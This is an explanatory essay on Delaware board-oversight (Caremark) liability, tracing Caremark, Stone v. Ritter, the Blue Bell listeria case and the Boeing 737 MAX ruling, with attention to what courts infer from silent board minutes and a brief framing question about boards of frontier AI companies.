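# Boeing's board records, Caremark liability, and what they imply for the boards of frontier AI companies

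## Directors' oversight duty and the suits that enforce it

In a Caremark claim, stockholders accuse a company's directors of disloyalty for failing, in bad faith, to oversee the company. The name comes from a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, a court without juries that hears a large share of the important corporate disputes in the United States. For years such claims rarely survived a first motion to dismiss. Then Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, revived a suit against the directors of an ice cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak, and Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let stockholders sue Boeing's directors over the two crashes of the 737 MAX. Both judges relied heavily on what they could not find in the boards' own records. They decided only that the suits could go forward and did not find any director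 liable, though people who summarise the cases often write as if they had.

### What a board does and what its members owe

In the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties to stockholders, wherever the company operates. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* allows any person or company to incorporate in Delaware regardless of residence. Many of the largest US companies have done so, attracted by its specialist judges and large body of precedent. Delaware's courts have therefore ruled on the boards of Caremark International in Illinois, the bank AmSouth in Alabama and Facebook in California.

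Stockholders own such a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* puts the company's business under the board's management or direction. In practice, the directors of a large company meet several times a year, and most have jobs elsewhere. They choose the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay, and vote on mergers and other major changes. They rely on what managers tell them for nearly everything else. The minutes are the official written summary of board meetings. They record who attended, which reports managers gave, and what the board resolved, usually with a few lines on the discussion. A company secretary or lawyer normally drafts them, and the board later approves them.

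Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) briefly defines. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to act prudently, and they breach it only through gross negligence. A director who approves a bad merger after a hurried meeting has, at worst, breached this duty. Loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own, so a director who takes a bribe from a supplier breaches it.

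Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company include a clause in its charter, or founding document, that frees directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. This protection, called exculpation, does not cover disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Under such a clause, a director who skims the safety papers and misses a warning owes no damages, but a director who knows that nobody reports to the board on safety, knows that she should fix that, and does nothing has acted in bad faith and is not protected. *Delaware Permits Corporations to Limit the Personal Liability of Senior Officers* (Kadosh, Milhalter and Ochoa, 2023) explains that charters have also been able to protect senior officers since August 2022. The protection for officers does not cover suits that stockholders bring on the company's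 behalf.

### Who may sue, and what they must show first

When a company pays a fine, or loses billions after a crash, the law treats the company as the injured party, so a claim against the directors who let it happen belongs to the company. Because a company's directors also decide whether it sues, the law allows a stockholder to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any recovery goes to the company.

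Delaware's judges are reluctant to let stockholders sue on a company's behalf, because each such suit takes a decision away from the board. The Delaware Supreme Court said in *Zuckerberg* that an impartial board might decline to pursue even a claim that would probably succeed, because of the time and money involved. Court of Chancery Rule 23.1 protects that choice by requiring a stockholder either to ask the board to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or to explain in detail why asking would be futile. In oversight cases, stockholders usually skip the demand and argue futility.

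*Rales v. Blasband* (1993) set the test for demand futility where the board made no decision, as in most oversight failures. The stockholder must plead facts that raise a reasonable doubt whether the board could have considered a demand with independent and disinterested judgment when the complaint was filed. Naming every director as a defendant is not enough, because otherwise any plaintiff could disqualify any board. But a director who faces "a substantial likelihood of liability" has a personal reason to vote against suing. If a majority of the directors are in that position, the stockholder may sue without making a demand.

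A claim of carelessness does not help excuse demand if the charter has an exculpation clause, since a director who cannot owe damages has little to fear from the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court settled that point in *Zuckerberg* and replaced the older tests with three questions about each director: whether the director received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims, or lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability. Demand is now excused if the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board. The opinion came sixteen days after the Boeing ruling, but the court expected the new test to give the same results as the old ones, so the earlier oversight cases remain good law.

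The count of disqualified directors can be close. Facebook's board had nine members, so the stockholder in *Zuckerberg* had to disqualify five. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three directors on appeal, and the stockholder conceded that two others were impartial. The stockholder therefore needed two of the remaining four, but the suit failed because the court found no grounds to disqualify three of them.

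Under this arrangement, a judge deciding whether a stockholder may start a suit has to estimate whether the directors would lose it. Much of the law on oversight therefore comes from rulings on motions to dismiss, which judges make before anyone has testified.

The stockholder must also meet that standard before discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony. An ordinary civil complaint need only give the defendant fair notice of the claim, and the plaintiff can then look for proof through discovery. Under Rule 23.1, the stockholder must plead the facts "with particularity" in the complaint itself, which in an oversight case means specific facts about what the directors knew and did. The judge draws reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favour, but only from those facts. Press reports and regulators' findings can establish that something went badly wrong inside the company,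 but they seldom reveal what happened in the boardroom.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, a right to inspect certain books and records before they sue. Board minutes are often the most useful records that a Section 220 demand produces.

### Caremark (1996)

Caremark International supplied infusion therapy, growth hormone and other treatments to patients outside hospitals. It had about 7,000 employees, ninety branches and a decentralised management. Federal law forbade health care providers to pay for referrals of patients covered by Medicare or Medicaid, the government insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes. Caremark's written policy also forbade such payments, but the company gave consulting contracts and research grants to doctors, some of whom prescribed its products.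 In August 1994 a federal grand jury indicted Caremark, two of its officers and others. According to the indictment, a Minneapolis physician had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark marketed. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to public bodies and private insurers. Stockholders sued the directors to recover that loss for the company.

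The stockholders settled for promises that the board would set up a compliance committee of four directors that met at least four times a year, that the full board would discuss changes in health care regulation twice a year, and that patients would receive written notice of Caremark's financial ties to whoever had referred them. In their opening proposal, the stockholders had also asked directors who were officers to give up stock options, but that demand was dropped in the negotiations. The directors paid nothing, and the stockholders' lawyers received $869,000 in fees and expenses.

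A derivative settlement needs a judge's approval. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor Allen (1996) had to decide only whether to approve one. This required him to estimate how strong the claims were, which led him to ask what directors must do to keep themselves informed.

Allen distinguished directors' bad decisions from failures to act that they never considered. When directors decide something in good faith and by a rational process, the business judgment rule protects them, and the judge does not ask whether the decision was wise, even if it looks "stupid" or "egregious" afterwards. Allen thought this leniency benefits investors, who can spread their money over many companies and so accept risks that directors would avoid if a court might later measure them against an ordinary prudent person.

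Directors' inaction was harder to treat as a breach of duty, because the leading precedent seemed to excuse it. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963) the Delaware Supreme Court had refused to hold directors liable for antitrust violations by employees, because directors without cause for suspicion need not operate "a corporate system of espionage". Allen read the case to mean that directors may assume their employees are honest but must have some means of finding out what the company is doing. He rejected a broader reading that would let a board do nothing until bad news reached it. He gave three reasons. The Supreme Court had since taken the board's role more seriously, especially in its takeover decisions. A board cannot supervise a company, as the statute requires, without timely information. And the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had raised the penalties for corporate crime and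 offered reductions to companies with compliance programmes, which any director acting rationally and in good faith would take into account.

From this he concluded that directors must attempt in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate information and reporting system exists. But how much detail the system should provide is a business judgment, and no system catches everything. Liability requires a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure" even to attempt a reasonable reporting system. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and he defended that difficulty, arguing that a demanding test of liability makes qualified people more willing to serve on boards.

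Caremark's directors were far from liable under that test. The documents from discovery included a contract guide that lawyers usually reviewed each year, an auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls, and an ethics manual with a confidential hotline. Managers had reported to the board on staff training, and experts had advised the board that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. On this record, Allen judged the claims "extremely weak" and approved the settlement.

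### Stone v. Ritter (2006)

For ten years the duty rested mainly on a trial judge's opinion approving a settlement. Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, so directors of a company with an exculpation clause could argue that they would never owe damages for neglecting it, and Caremark's defendants had argued this. The Delaware Supreme Court removed that defense when Justice Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, adopted the Caremark standard and placed it under the duty of loyalty.

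The case concerned AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches in six states. Two men had used custodial accounts there to run a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The bank had failed to file the suspicious-transaction reports that federal law requires, and in 2004 it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The Treasury bureau that polices money laundering found that the bank's compliance programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The stockholders who sued conceded that the directors had received no red flags, meaning evidence of wrongdoing or danger that called for a response. They argued that the board had never put a proper system in place.

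Holland described two forms of oversight claim. In the first, which lawyers now call prong one, the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In the second, prong two, they had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. Plaintiffs usually argue prong two by pointing to red flags that the board saw and knowingly ignored.

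Either way, the plaintiff must show scienter, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. A director who knows of a duty to act and intentionally does nothing consciously disregards that duty, which is bad faith. Because a director cannot serve a company loyally in bad faith, the failure breaches the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care, even if the director gained nothing by it. No clause under section 102(b)(7) can excuse such a breach.

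The stockholder has a heavy burden of proof, because gross negligence is not enough and they must show bad faith. Directors do not record their own bad faith in the minutes, so a judge normally has to infer it from how complete the neglect was or how plain the warning was.

AmSouth's directors won, again largely because of documents. Holland wrote that the stockholders sought in their complaint "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith". The accounting firm KPMG had reviewed the bank's compliance programme on regulators' orders, and the stockholders had incorporated its report into their complaint. The report described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, presentations to the board in each of the previous five years, and quarterly oversight by a board committee. Documents that stockholders obtain through inspection can also defeat their suit. In response to a Section 220 demand,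 the bank had produced a policy against money laundering that the board had adopted four months before the bank learned that it was under criminal investigation.

The regulator's finding of inadequate oversight did not change the result, because prong one requires a good-faith effort to set up an oversight system, and AmSouth's board plainly had such a system. There is a case for this standard, since any large company will sometimes break the law despite honest supervision, and a judge who reasons back from a disaster will tend to find the supervision inadequate. The drawback is that committees, policies and annual presentations are easy to document, but it is much harder to tell from documents whether any director was paying attention.

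### From disaster to settlement

Oversight suits that make progress tend to follow the same course. A disaster costs the company a great deal of money. Stockholders inspect the board's records, then write a complaint based on what they found and what they expected to find but didn't. The directors move to dismiss, and the judge decides whether the alleged facts put enough of the directors at substantial risk of liability. If the motion succeeds, the suit usually ends. If it fails, discovery begins, and the directors face questioning under oath and perhaps a trial. The parties commonly settle, so judges seldom decide whether the directors acted in bad faith. For the boards of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, the question is whether the threat of such a suit would lead to real oversight or only to board minutes written for a court to read later.

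## Marchand v. Barnhill and what courts infer from silent minutes

The suit that revived Caremark claims in 2019 concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made ice cream and little else. The Kruse family had run it since 1919. In the years before the outbreak, Paul Kruse was chief executive, and he and his cousin Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, were responsible for plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. The facts in Strine's opinion come from a stockholder's complaint, and the stockholder took many of them from records obtained through a Section 220 demand. At the pleading stage, the court had to assume his specific allegations were true.

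Inspectors had found problems at the plants for years. In July 2009 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant. They returned ten months later and cited ten violations, including another drip and a spider with its web near the ingredients. In Alabama, state inspectors repeatedly ordered cleaning and repairs. The company's own tests for listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew of these results, but the board's minutes show no discussion of them.

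| Board meeting | What managers had received around that time | What the minutes show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January 2014 | Two presumptive positive listeria reports from an outside laboratory in the previous ten days | Nothing about listeria |
| 29 April 2014 | More positive listeria tests in Oklahoma, and three counts of coliform bacteria, a sign of poor sanitation, far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from the state environmental regulator |
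| 30 September 2014 | Repeated positive listeria tests during the year | News that a sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Notice six days earlier that Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | A limited recall two days earlier | A report that the FDA was working with Texas inspectors on the recall |
| 25 March 2015 | A suspected link between Blue Bell products and infections in Kansas, and a second recall | A resolution supporting the chief executive, managers and employees |

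On 20 April 2015 Blue Bell recalled everything it sold. According to the opinion, eight adults fell ill and three of them died, while Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream Listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019) reports ten or more officially recognised illnesses. The company shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran short of cash. To survive, it took a $125 million credit line from an outside investor and sold the same investor, for $100 million, the right to acquire 42% of the company. That deal diluted the existing stockholders, and one of them, Jack Marchand, sued in August 2017.

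### Why one court dismissed the suit and the next revived it

Marchand brought one claim against Kruse and Bridges for knowingly disregarding the risk of contamination, and another against the directors under Caremark's first prong. The Court of Chancery dismissed both claims in September 2018.

The lower court dismissed the claim against the two managers because Marchand fell one boardroom vote short. Blue Bell's eleven directors held fifteen votes, because the new investor's representative had five. Marchand needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors with eight votes, and the judge thought he had done so for only seven. The Supreme Court also doubted the impartiality of W.J. Rankin, which brought the total to eight. Rankin was a retired chief financial officer who had started as assistant to Kruse's father, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to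 name a college building after him. He had once voted against letting Paul Kruse be both chairman and chief executive, but Strine thought that suing a member of the family would be much harder for him than casting that vote.

On the oversight claim, the two courts disagreed about whose reporting system counts. The Court of Chancery noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for customer complaints, and an outside laboratory and auditor. Kruse and Bridges regularly reported to the board on operations. The judge therefore concluded that the company had a system and that Marchand was really complaining about how well it worked. That reasoning has some force, since AmSouth's directors had won *Stone v. Ritter* on the same distinction between a bad system and no system.

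Strine kept the distinction and said he was not judging how effective any system had been. But he looked for a system that served the board, and the manuals and laboratory tests had informed only the managers. He listed six deficiencies that Marchand had fairly alleged from the company's records:

- No board committee addressed food safety.
- No regular process or protocol required managers to keep the board informed about food safety practices, risks or reports.
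- The board had no schedule, quarterly or twice-yearly for instance, for considering food safety risks.
- In a key period before the deaths, managers received reports that could count as warnings, and the minutes contain no evidence that they told the board.
- Managers gave the board some favourable information about food safety but not important reports that presented a very different picture.
- The records of board meetings contain no suggestion of regular discussion of food safety.

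Boards create committees by formal resolution, so a missing committee is easy to establish. It is harder to determine from documents whether anyone told the directors about listeria, and on that point Strine relied on the absence of any mention in the minutes.

Strine wrote that a board must "try" to put in place a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting, and like Allen, he left the design to the directors. He noted that when directors had won earlier cases, the plaintiffs had usually had to concede that the board had a relevant committee, a protocol for regular reports, or outside monitors or advisers. Blue Bell's directors answered that managers regularly discussed "operational issues" with them. Strine replied that if that were enough, Caremark would be "a chimera", because managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of every company.

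The directors also argued that food safety law already required controls, that government inspectors visited the plants, and that managers received the results. Strine replied that such rules are not typically directed at boards. Obeying them showed, at best, that managers were following standard legal requirements "in a nominal way", not that the directors had arranged to hear about food safety themselves. A company can therefore comply with every rule its regulator applies while its board makes no attempt at oversight.

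Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, and later judges and lawyers took up the phrase. He tied the duty to a company's "central compliance risks" but did not explain how to identify them in harder cases. Blue Bell was an easy case because it had one main product, a food whose safety the law regulated. The risks a board must watch would be much more open to dispute at a company with many businesses, or with a dangerous product that few laws cover.

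### How other judges have used missing records

Mozal and Seal (2020) point out in *Three Is Not a Trend* that two Caremark claims survived motions to dismiss in the year after *Marchand*. In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), a prong-two case, the stockholders alleged that a cancer drug developer's board had a reporting system and ignored what came through it. *Hughes v. Hu* was about missing records, and Mozal and Seal warned lawyers not to read it as a change in the law.

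*Hughes v. Hu* (Laster, 2020) concerned Kandi Technologies, a Delaware company based in China that made parts for electric vehicles. Kandi had trouble accounting for related-party transactions, meaning deals with its insiders, their families or their other businesses. One of its five largest customers belonged to the chief executive's son and appeared in the books under a different name. In March 2014 Kandi admitted that its financial controls were inadequate and promised to fix them. Three years later it announced it would have to restate its accounts from 2014 onwards.

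A stockholder asked to inspect the board's records on these matters. After long negotiations, Kandi produced some documents and agreed in writing that anything else he had requested either did not exist or was privileged (legally confidential). Given this agreement, Laster reasoned that if an event would normally have left a document and the company produced none, the plaintiff could fairly ask the court to infer that the event did not happen.

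The stockholder had requested minutes of relevant discussions going back to the end of 2009, but Kandi produced none from before May 2014. Laster inferred that the board had held no earlier meetings on those subjects. According to the minutes Kandi did produce, the audit committee, the directors responsible for checking the accounts, reviewed a set of approval procedures and adopted a policy on related-party transactions. Kandi produced neither document, so Laster inferred that the documents did not exist or did not meaningfully restrict the insiders. The committee had met for 45 minutes and then 40 minutes in May 2014, for 50 minutes in March 2015, and for 30 minutes a year later. Laster thought it could not have done its job in that time, and held that four of the six directors who would have considered a demand faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

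Laster relied on an earlier Delaware decision, *In re Tyson Foods* (2007). A company has every reason to hand over documents that clear its directors, so a judge can reasonably assume that it would hand over any it had. Three months after *Hughes*, the Court of Chancery again treated an absence of records as support for an inference of wrongdoing, according to Young Conaway's *Woods v. Sahara Enterprises, Inc.* Zurn drew the same kind of inference about Boeing's board in 2021.

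*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) involved the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. According to National Law Review's *Chancery Court Sustains Derivative Action Alleging Caremark Claims*, the court found that the complaint supported an inference that directors and officers had consciously disregarded red flags about the packaging and distribution of cancer drugs, and it denied the motion to dismiss in full.

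Silent minutes help stockholders less reliably under prong two than under prong one. Under prong one, minutes that never mention safety help stockholders show that the board had no system for monitoring it. Under prong two, stockholders must show that the directors knew of a warning, and minutes that never mention the warning make this harder. Silence helps them only if they have other proof that the warning reached the board, because the lack of any recorded response then suggests that the directors ignored it.

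The stockholders in *Chou* did not win in the end. A special litigation committee, which a board appoints to decide how to handle a derivative suit, asked the court to end the case. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Finds that Directors' Membership at Same Golf Club Is Not Disabling or Suspicious* (2023) reports that the court agreed in November 2023.

Full records can defeat a suit at the outset. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed a later oversight suit against Boeing's directors, about a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The stockholders' own complaint had documented the board's oversight system. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* quotes Zurn's observation that the complaint contained ninety-five pages "reciting routine board and committee reports, presentations, and updates".

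### How much silence proves

One way to check the inference is with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose that before reading a meeting's minutes, a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the directors discussed safety. Suppose also that minutes leave out 10% of safety discussions and never record one that did not take place. All the numbers in this example are invented.

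Suppose directors discussed safety at 100 of 200 board meetings, and the minutes omit 10 of those discussions. A judge would have 110 sets of silent minutes, meaning minutes that don't mention safety, and the directors would have discussed it at 10 of those meetings, or about 9%. If the minutes instead omit 70% of safety discussions, there are 170 silent sets, and the directors discussed safety at 70 of those meetings, or about 41%. In general, if *p* is the chance that a discussion took place, as estimated before anyone reads the minutes, and *m* is the share of discussions that minutes omit, then the chance that a discussion took place when the minutes are silent is *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

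Directors can fairly object that terse minutes are normal. Minutes summarise a meeting, and a lawyer who expects litigation may keep them short. The April 2014 minutes of Blue Bell's board record a brief discussion of plant operations, which could in principle have included a worried conversation about laboratory results. The strength of an inference from silence therefore depends heavily on how much minutes normally leave out, which neither Strine nor Laster tried to estimate.

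One answer is that Marchand's claim covered a series of meetings. If the directors had discussed safety at six meetings, and each set of minutes had an independent 70% chance of omitting the discussion, all six sets would be silent only about 12% of the time. Starting again from even odds, six silent sets would leave about an 11% chance that the discussions had taken place. But assuming independence probably overstates the evidence, because the same person often drafts a board's minutes year after year. If that person habitually leaves safety out, the sixth silent set adds little to the first.

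Before the recalls, the only safety news in Blue Bell's minutes was good. Someone who recorded a successful sanitation audit would presumably also have recorded positive listeria tests if the board had heard about them. This makes it less plausible that the minutes often left out what directors were told. But if the drafter was keeping the reassuring parts of meetings and leaving out the bad news, the recorded good news is weak evidence of what else the directors heard.

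The best reply to the objection is that minutes are only part of the record. A board that regularly considers safety usually also has agendas, slides and written reports. Short minutes are common, but it would be strange for all of those papers to be missing too. The inference in *Hughes* is stronger than one drawn from the wording of minutes alone because Kandi had agreed that it had nothing more to produce except privileged material, and its minutes mentioned documents it could not supply.

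A judge deciding a motion to dismiss needs only a reasonable inference, not 91% certainty, and an inference can be reasonable even if there is a 41% chance that it is wrong. Laster noted that the Supreme Court had rejected as "unduly onerous" a rule requiring plaintiffs to show a reasonable probability of success at this stage. A federal judge had already dismissed securities fraud suits over Kandi's restated accounts, because federal law required facts supporting a *strong* inference of scienter. Laster needed only a reasonable inference that the directors had failed in bad faith to oversee the accounts.

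A good practical argument for the lower standard is that the company controls its records and the stockholder cannot question anyone yet. If a judge wrongly infers that a discussion never happened, the directors can later testify about it or produce their notes, but nobody is likely to ask them if the judge wrongly dismisses the suit. However, most surviving suits settle, so an inference meant to be provisional is often the last thing a court decides about the directors' conduct.

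Even if silent minutes correctly indicate that a board never discussed safety, they do not prove bad faith. Directors may fail to discuss safety because they are complacent, or because they trust managers who have misled them, and neither amounts to scienter. Strine thought that, at the pleading stage, a court could infer bad faith if directors made no effort at all to learn about a risk as central to the company as food safety was to Blue Bell. Whether Blue Bell's directors had in fact acted in bad faith was a question for trial.

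### The Blue Bell trial

The suit took almost seven more years to reach one. In April 2020 investors in a related Blue Bell partnership settled their own suit over the outbreak for $60 million. The deal consisted of a cancelled loan of $45.2 million and $15 million in cash (Pusey, 2020, *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M*). Blue Bell later argued that this settlement had also ended Marchand's case, but Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected that argument in December 2025.

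Meanwhile a special litigation committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the outbreak and, unusually, decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, but then handed them back. Marchand had died in 2022, and in April 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2024) authorised his estate to continue on the company's behalf. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), which traces this history, adds that Paul Kruse had by then pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the outbreak and paid a fine.

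The trial ran from February to late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first Caremark trial and described a win for the directors as highly probable, but noted that their testimony had raised doubts about the company's reporting system. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026), Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale.

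Current and former Blue Bell officials also gave the court their own account of what the minutes had left out. They said the board met unusually often and that key facts about food safety were available to it before anyone fell ill, according to KWHI's *JUDGE CHALLENGES BLUE BELL'S DEFENSE IN SHAREHOLDER LAWSUIT* (2026). The estate's lawyers replied that managers had too much power to decide what was worth sharing. At a hearing KWHI reported in August 2026, Cook questioned the defence's claim that managers had seen no connection between coliform bacteria and listeria, since the company had started testing for pathogens after the US Army, a major customer, complained about coliform levels. The estate puts the company's losses at $346 million. The directors and officers could be personally liable if Cook finds that they breached their duties.

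## The Boeing ruling of 2021 and the records behind it

On 7 September 2021 Zurn ruled that stockholders could sue Boeing's directors on the company's behalf over the 737 MAX. The lead plaintiffs were New York State's pension fund for public employees, which held about 1.2 million shares, and a fund for Colorado's firefighters and police officers, which held about 9,000. To sue without first demanding that the board do so, they had to show that a majority of the twelve directors in office when the suit began, in November 2019, faced a substantial likelihood of liability, and they tried to show this for nine.

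Zurn took her facts from the complaint and the documents behind it, and at that stage she had to accept specific allegations as true. Her account of what Boeing's managers and directors knew and did is therefore the stockholders' account. The directors disputed much of it, and it was never tested at trial. They agreed to a $237.5 million settlement that November, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing and the Ongoing Evolution of Director Responsibilities* (2021), and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022) closed the case.

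### The plane and the crashes

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo. Designing a new plane could have taken ten years, so the company put larger engines on its existing 737. These sat differently on the wings, and the plane tended to tilt its nose too far up. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Originally, MCAS activated only when both the G-force and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, were high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing dropped the G-force condition so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. After that, a high reading from a single sensor on the outside of the plane could activate MCAS repeatedly, and ice, lightning or a bird could make that sensor fail. Boeing's analysis found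 that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four.

Pilots at US airlines had no specific information about MCAS in their manuals or training materials. Boeing had promised customers that pilots could learn to fly the MAX on a tablet computer, without expensive simulator sessions. Boeing's chief technical pilot had urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the agency's report on training.

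On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots searched a checklist that did not cover it. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, MCAS would cause an average of one fatal crash every two or three years among the MAX planes already flying. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board, although the pilots had followed Boeing's recommended emergency procedures. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other major aviation regulator had done so.

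### What the board heard before the first crash

From 2011 until August 2019 Boeing's board had five standing committees: audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance. None of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee came closest to covering it, because it was responsible for risk in general. Every year it reviewed the main risks that business units had identified through a process called Enterprise Risk Visibility, and reported them to the full board. But the stockholders alleged that this process concentrated on production and finance, and that the committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the MAX from the start of its development to its grounding. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The stockholders named six US airlines whose boards did have such tools.

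The word "safety" in Boeing's board papers often referred to injuries among factory workers, as in presentations on a programme called Go for Zero. Elsewhere it was part of a slogan.

Boeing also had an internal body for airplane safety, the Safety Review Board, but it had no link to the board of directors or means of reporting to it. Middle managers such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer dealt with the concerns it received. In the summer of 2018 a longtime engineer at the MAX plant in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". At a meeting he said that the military had shut down larger operations over lesser safety problems. The manager replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization". According to the complaint, no warning of this kind reached the directors.

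The minutes of August 2011 record the board's approval of the MAX and list the aims of the redesign as increasing value for customers, keeping market share and an advantage over Airbus, reducing risk, and allowing investment in wide-body planes. The minutes alone are weak evidence that the directors did not discuss safety, since a summary of strategy need not list every question they asked. But the stockholders also cited three people who attended the meeting. By their account, the directors asked about engine options, staffing, possible delays and contract penalties, and nobody asked whether the larger engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive, James McNerney, full authority over the final specifications, so he never had to bring the design back to the directors.

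### Between the two crashes

Management first wrote to the directors about Lion Air a week after the crash. In a half-page email, Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive and chairman, wrote "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe" and did not mention MCAS. Over the next two days, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the FAA issued an emergency directive declaring an "unsafe condition". On 12 November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. The next day Arthur Collins, a director, forwarded Muilenburg a news summary and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. In a memo to the directors that day, Muilenburg called the article "categorically false" and blamed the Lion Air crew.

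The board first met about the crash by telephone on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Muilenburg's invitation described the call as "optional" because many directors had plans with family and friends. There are no minutes, and the main evidence of what the directors heard is a set of talking points that managers prepared. They covered how MCAS works, a planned software update, possible mistakes by Lion Air's repair shop, the FAA chief's confidence in the plane, and Boeing's stock price. The stockholders' lawyer objected that these were only a draft and that nobody had shown Muilenburg used them. Zurn considered them anyway because the stockholders had relied on them in their complaint and brief.

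The complaint described this call as an optional update, while *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (Abrams and Shindel, 2021) described it as a special board meeting "devoted solely to the topic of the Lion Air accident". The directors had no minutes of the call, which would have recorded who joined, what they asked and how long they stayed. Their only record was their managers' notes.

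At the regular board meeting on 16 and 17 December, the schedule gave five minutes to eight "watch items", one of which was the supply and factory problems delaying MAX deliveries. It gave another five minutes to a four-page legal memo, which covered Lion Air among other matters, and ten minutes to compliance risks. The presentation for the executive session also listed the crash as a "Hot Topic". Directors can spend longer on a subject than the schedule allows, but the stockholders could contrast this schedule with the meeting the following April, after the second crash, when the board spent about two hours and fifteen minutes on the MAX.

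In January Muilenburg opened his monthly update to the directors with one paragraph on the Lion Air investigation and then moved on to orders, cash and factory output. His February update did not mention the crash and reported that Boeing's stock had recently closed at a record high.

The board next met on 24 and 25 February 2019. An addendum to the minutes, summarising a legal update from the general counsel, Michael Luttig, states that the directors "decided to delay any investigation until the conclusion of the regulatory investigations", or until they thought one appropriate. This may be the most damaging entry in the formal record, because it shows that the directors considered investigating and chose to wait. By then the Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation into whether Boeing had defrauded the FAA. That month Boeing handed over text messages in which the chief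 technical pilot had told a colleague that he "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Muilenburg and Luttig learned of them early in 2019. The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed thirteen days after the board meeting ended.

### How the record matched *Marchand*

Zurn found these allegations "remarkably similar" to the six deficiencies that Strine had listed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. She followed his list closely, though she said it was not a prescription for every board. Airplane safety was as central to Boeing's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's, and both were regulated. Boeing's board had no committee for airplane safety, set aside no regular time for it at meetings, and did not require managers to report on it. Muilenburg therefore wrote to the directors when he chose to, and he wrote to reassure them.

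Managers knew about employees' complaints and the ten-second analysis. After the Lion Air crash, they also knew that Boeing's own risk assessment had found an unacceptable danger of another catastrophe. The stockholders alleged that the managers told the board none of this. Like Strine, Zurn treated the unreported warnings as further evidence that the board had no reporting system. Muilenburg chaired the board, but the defence did not argue that his knowledge counted as the board's. That argument might have helped the directors under prong one, but it would have hurt them under prong two by conceding that the board had known of the danger.

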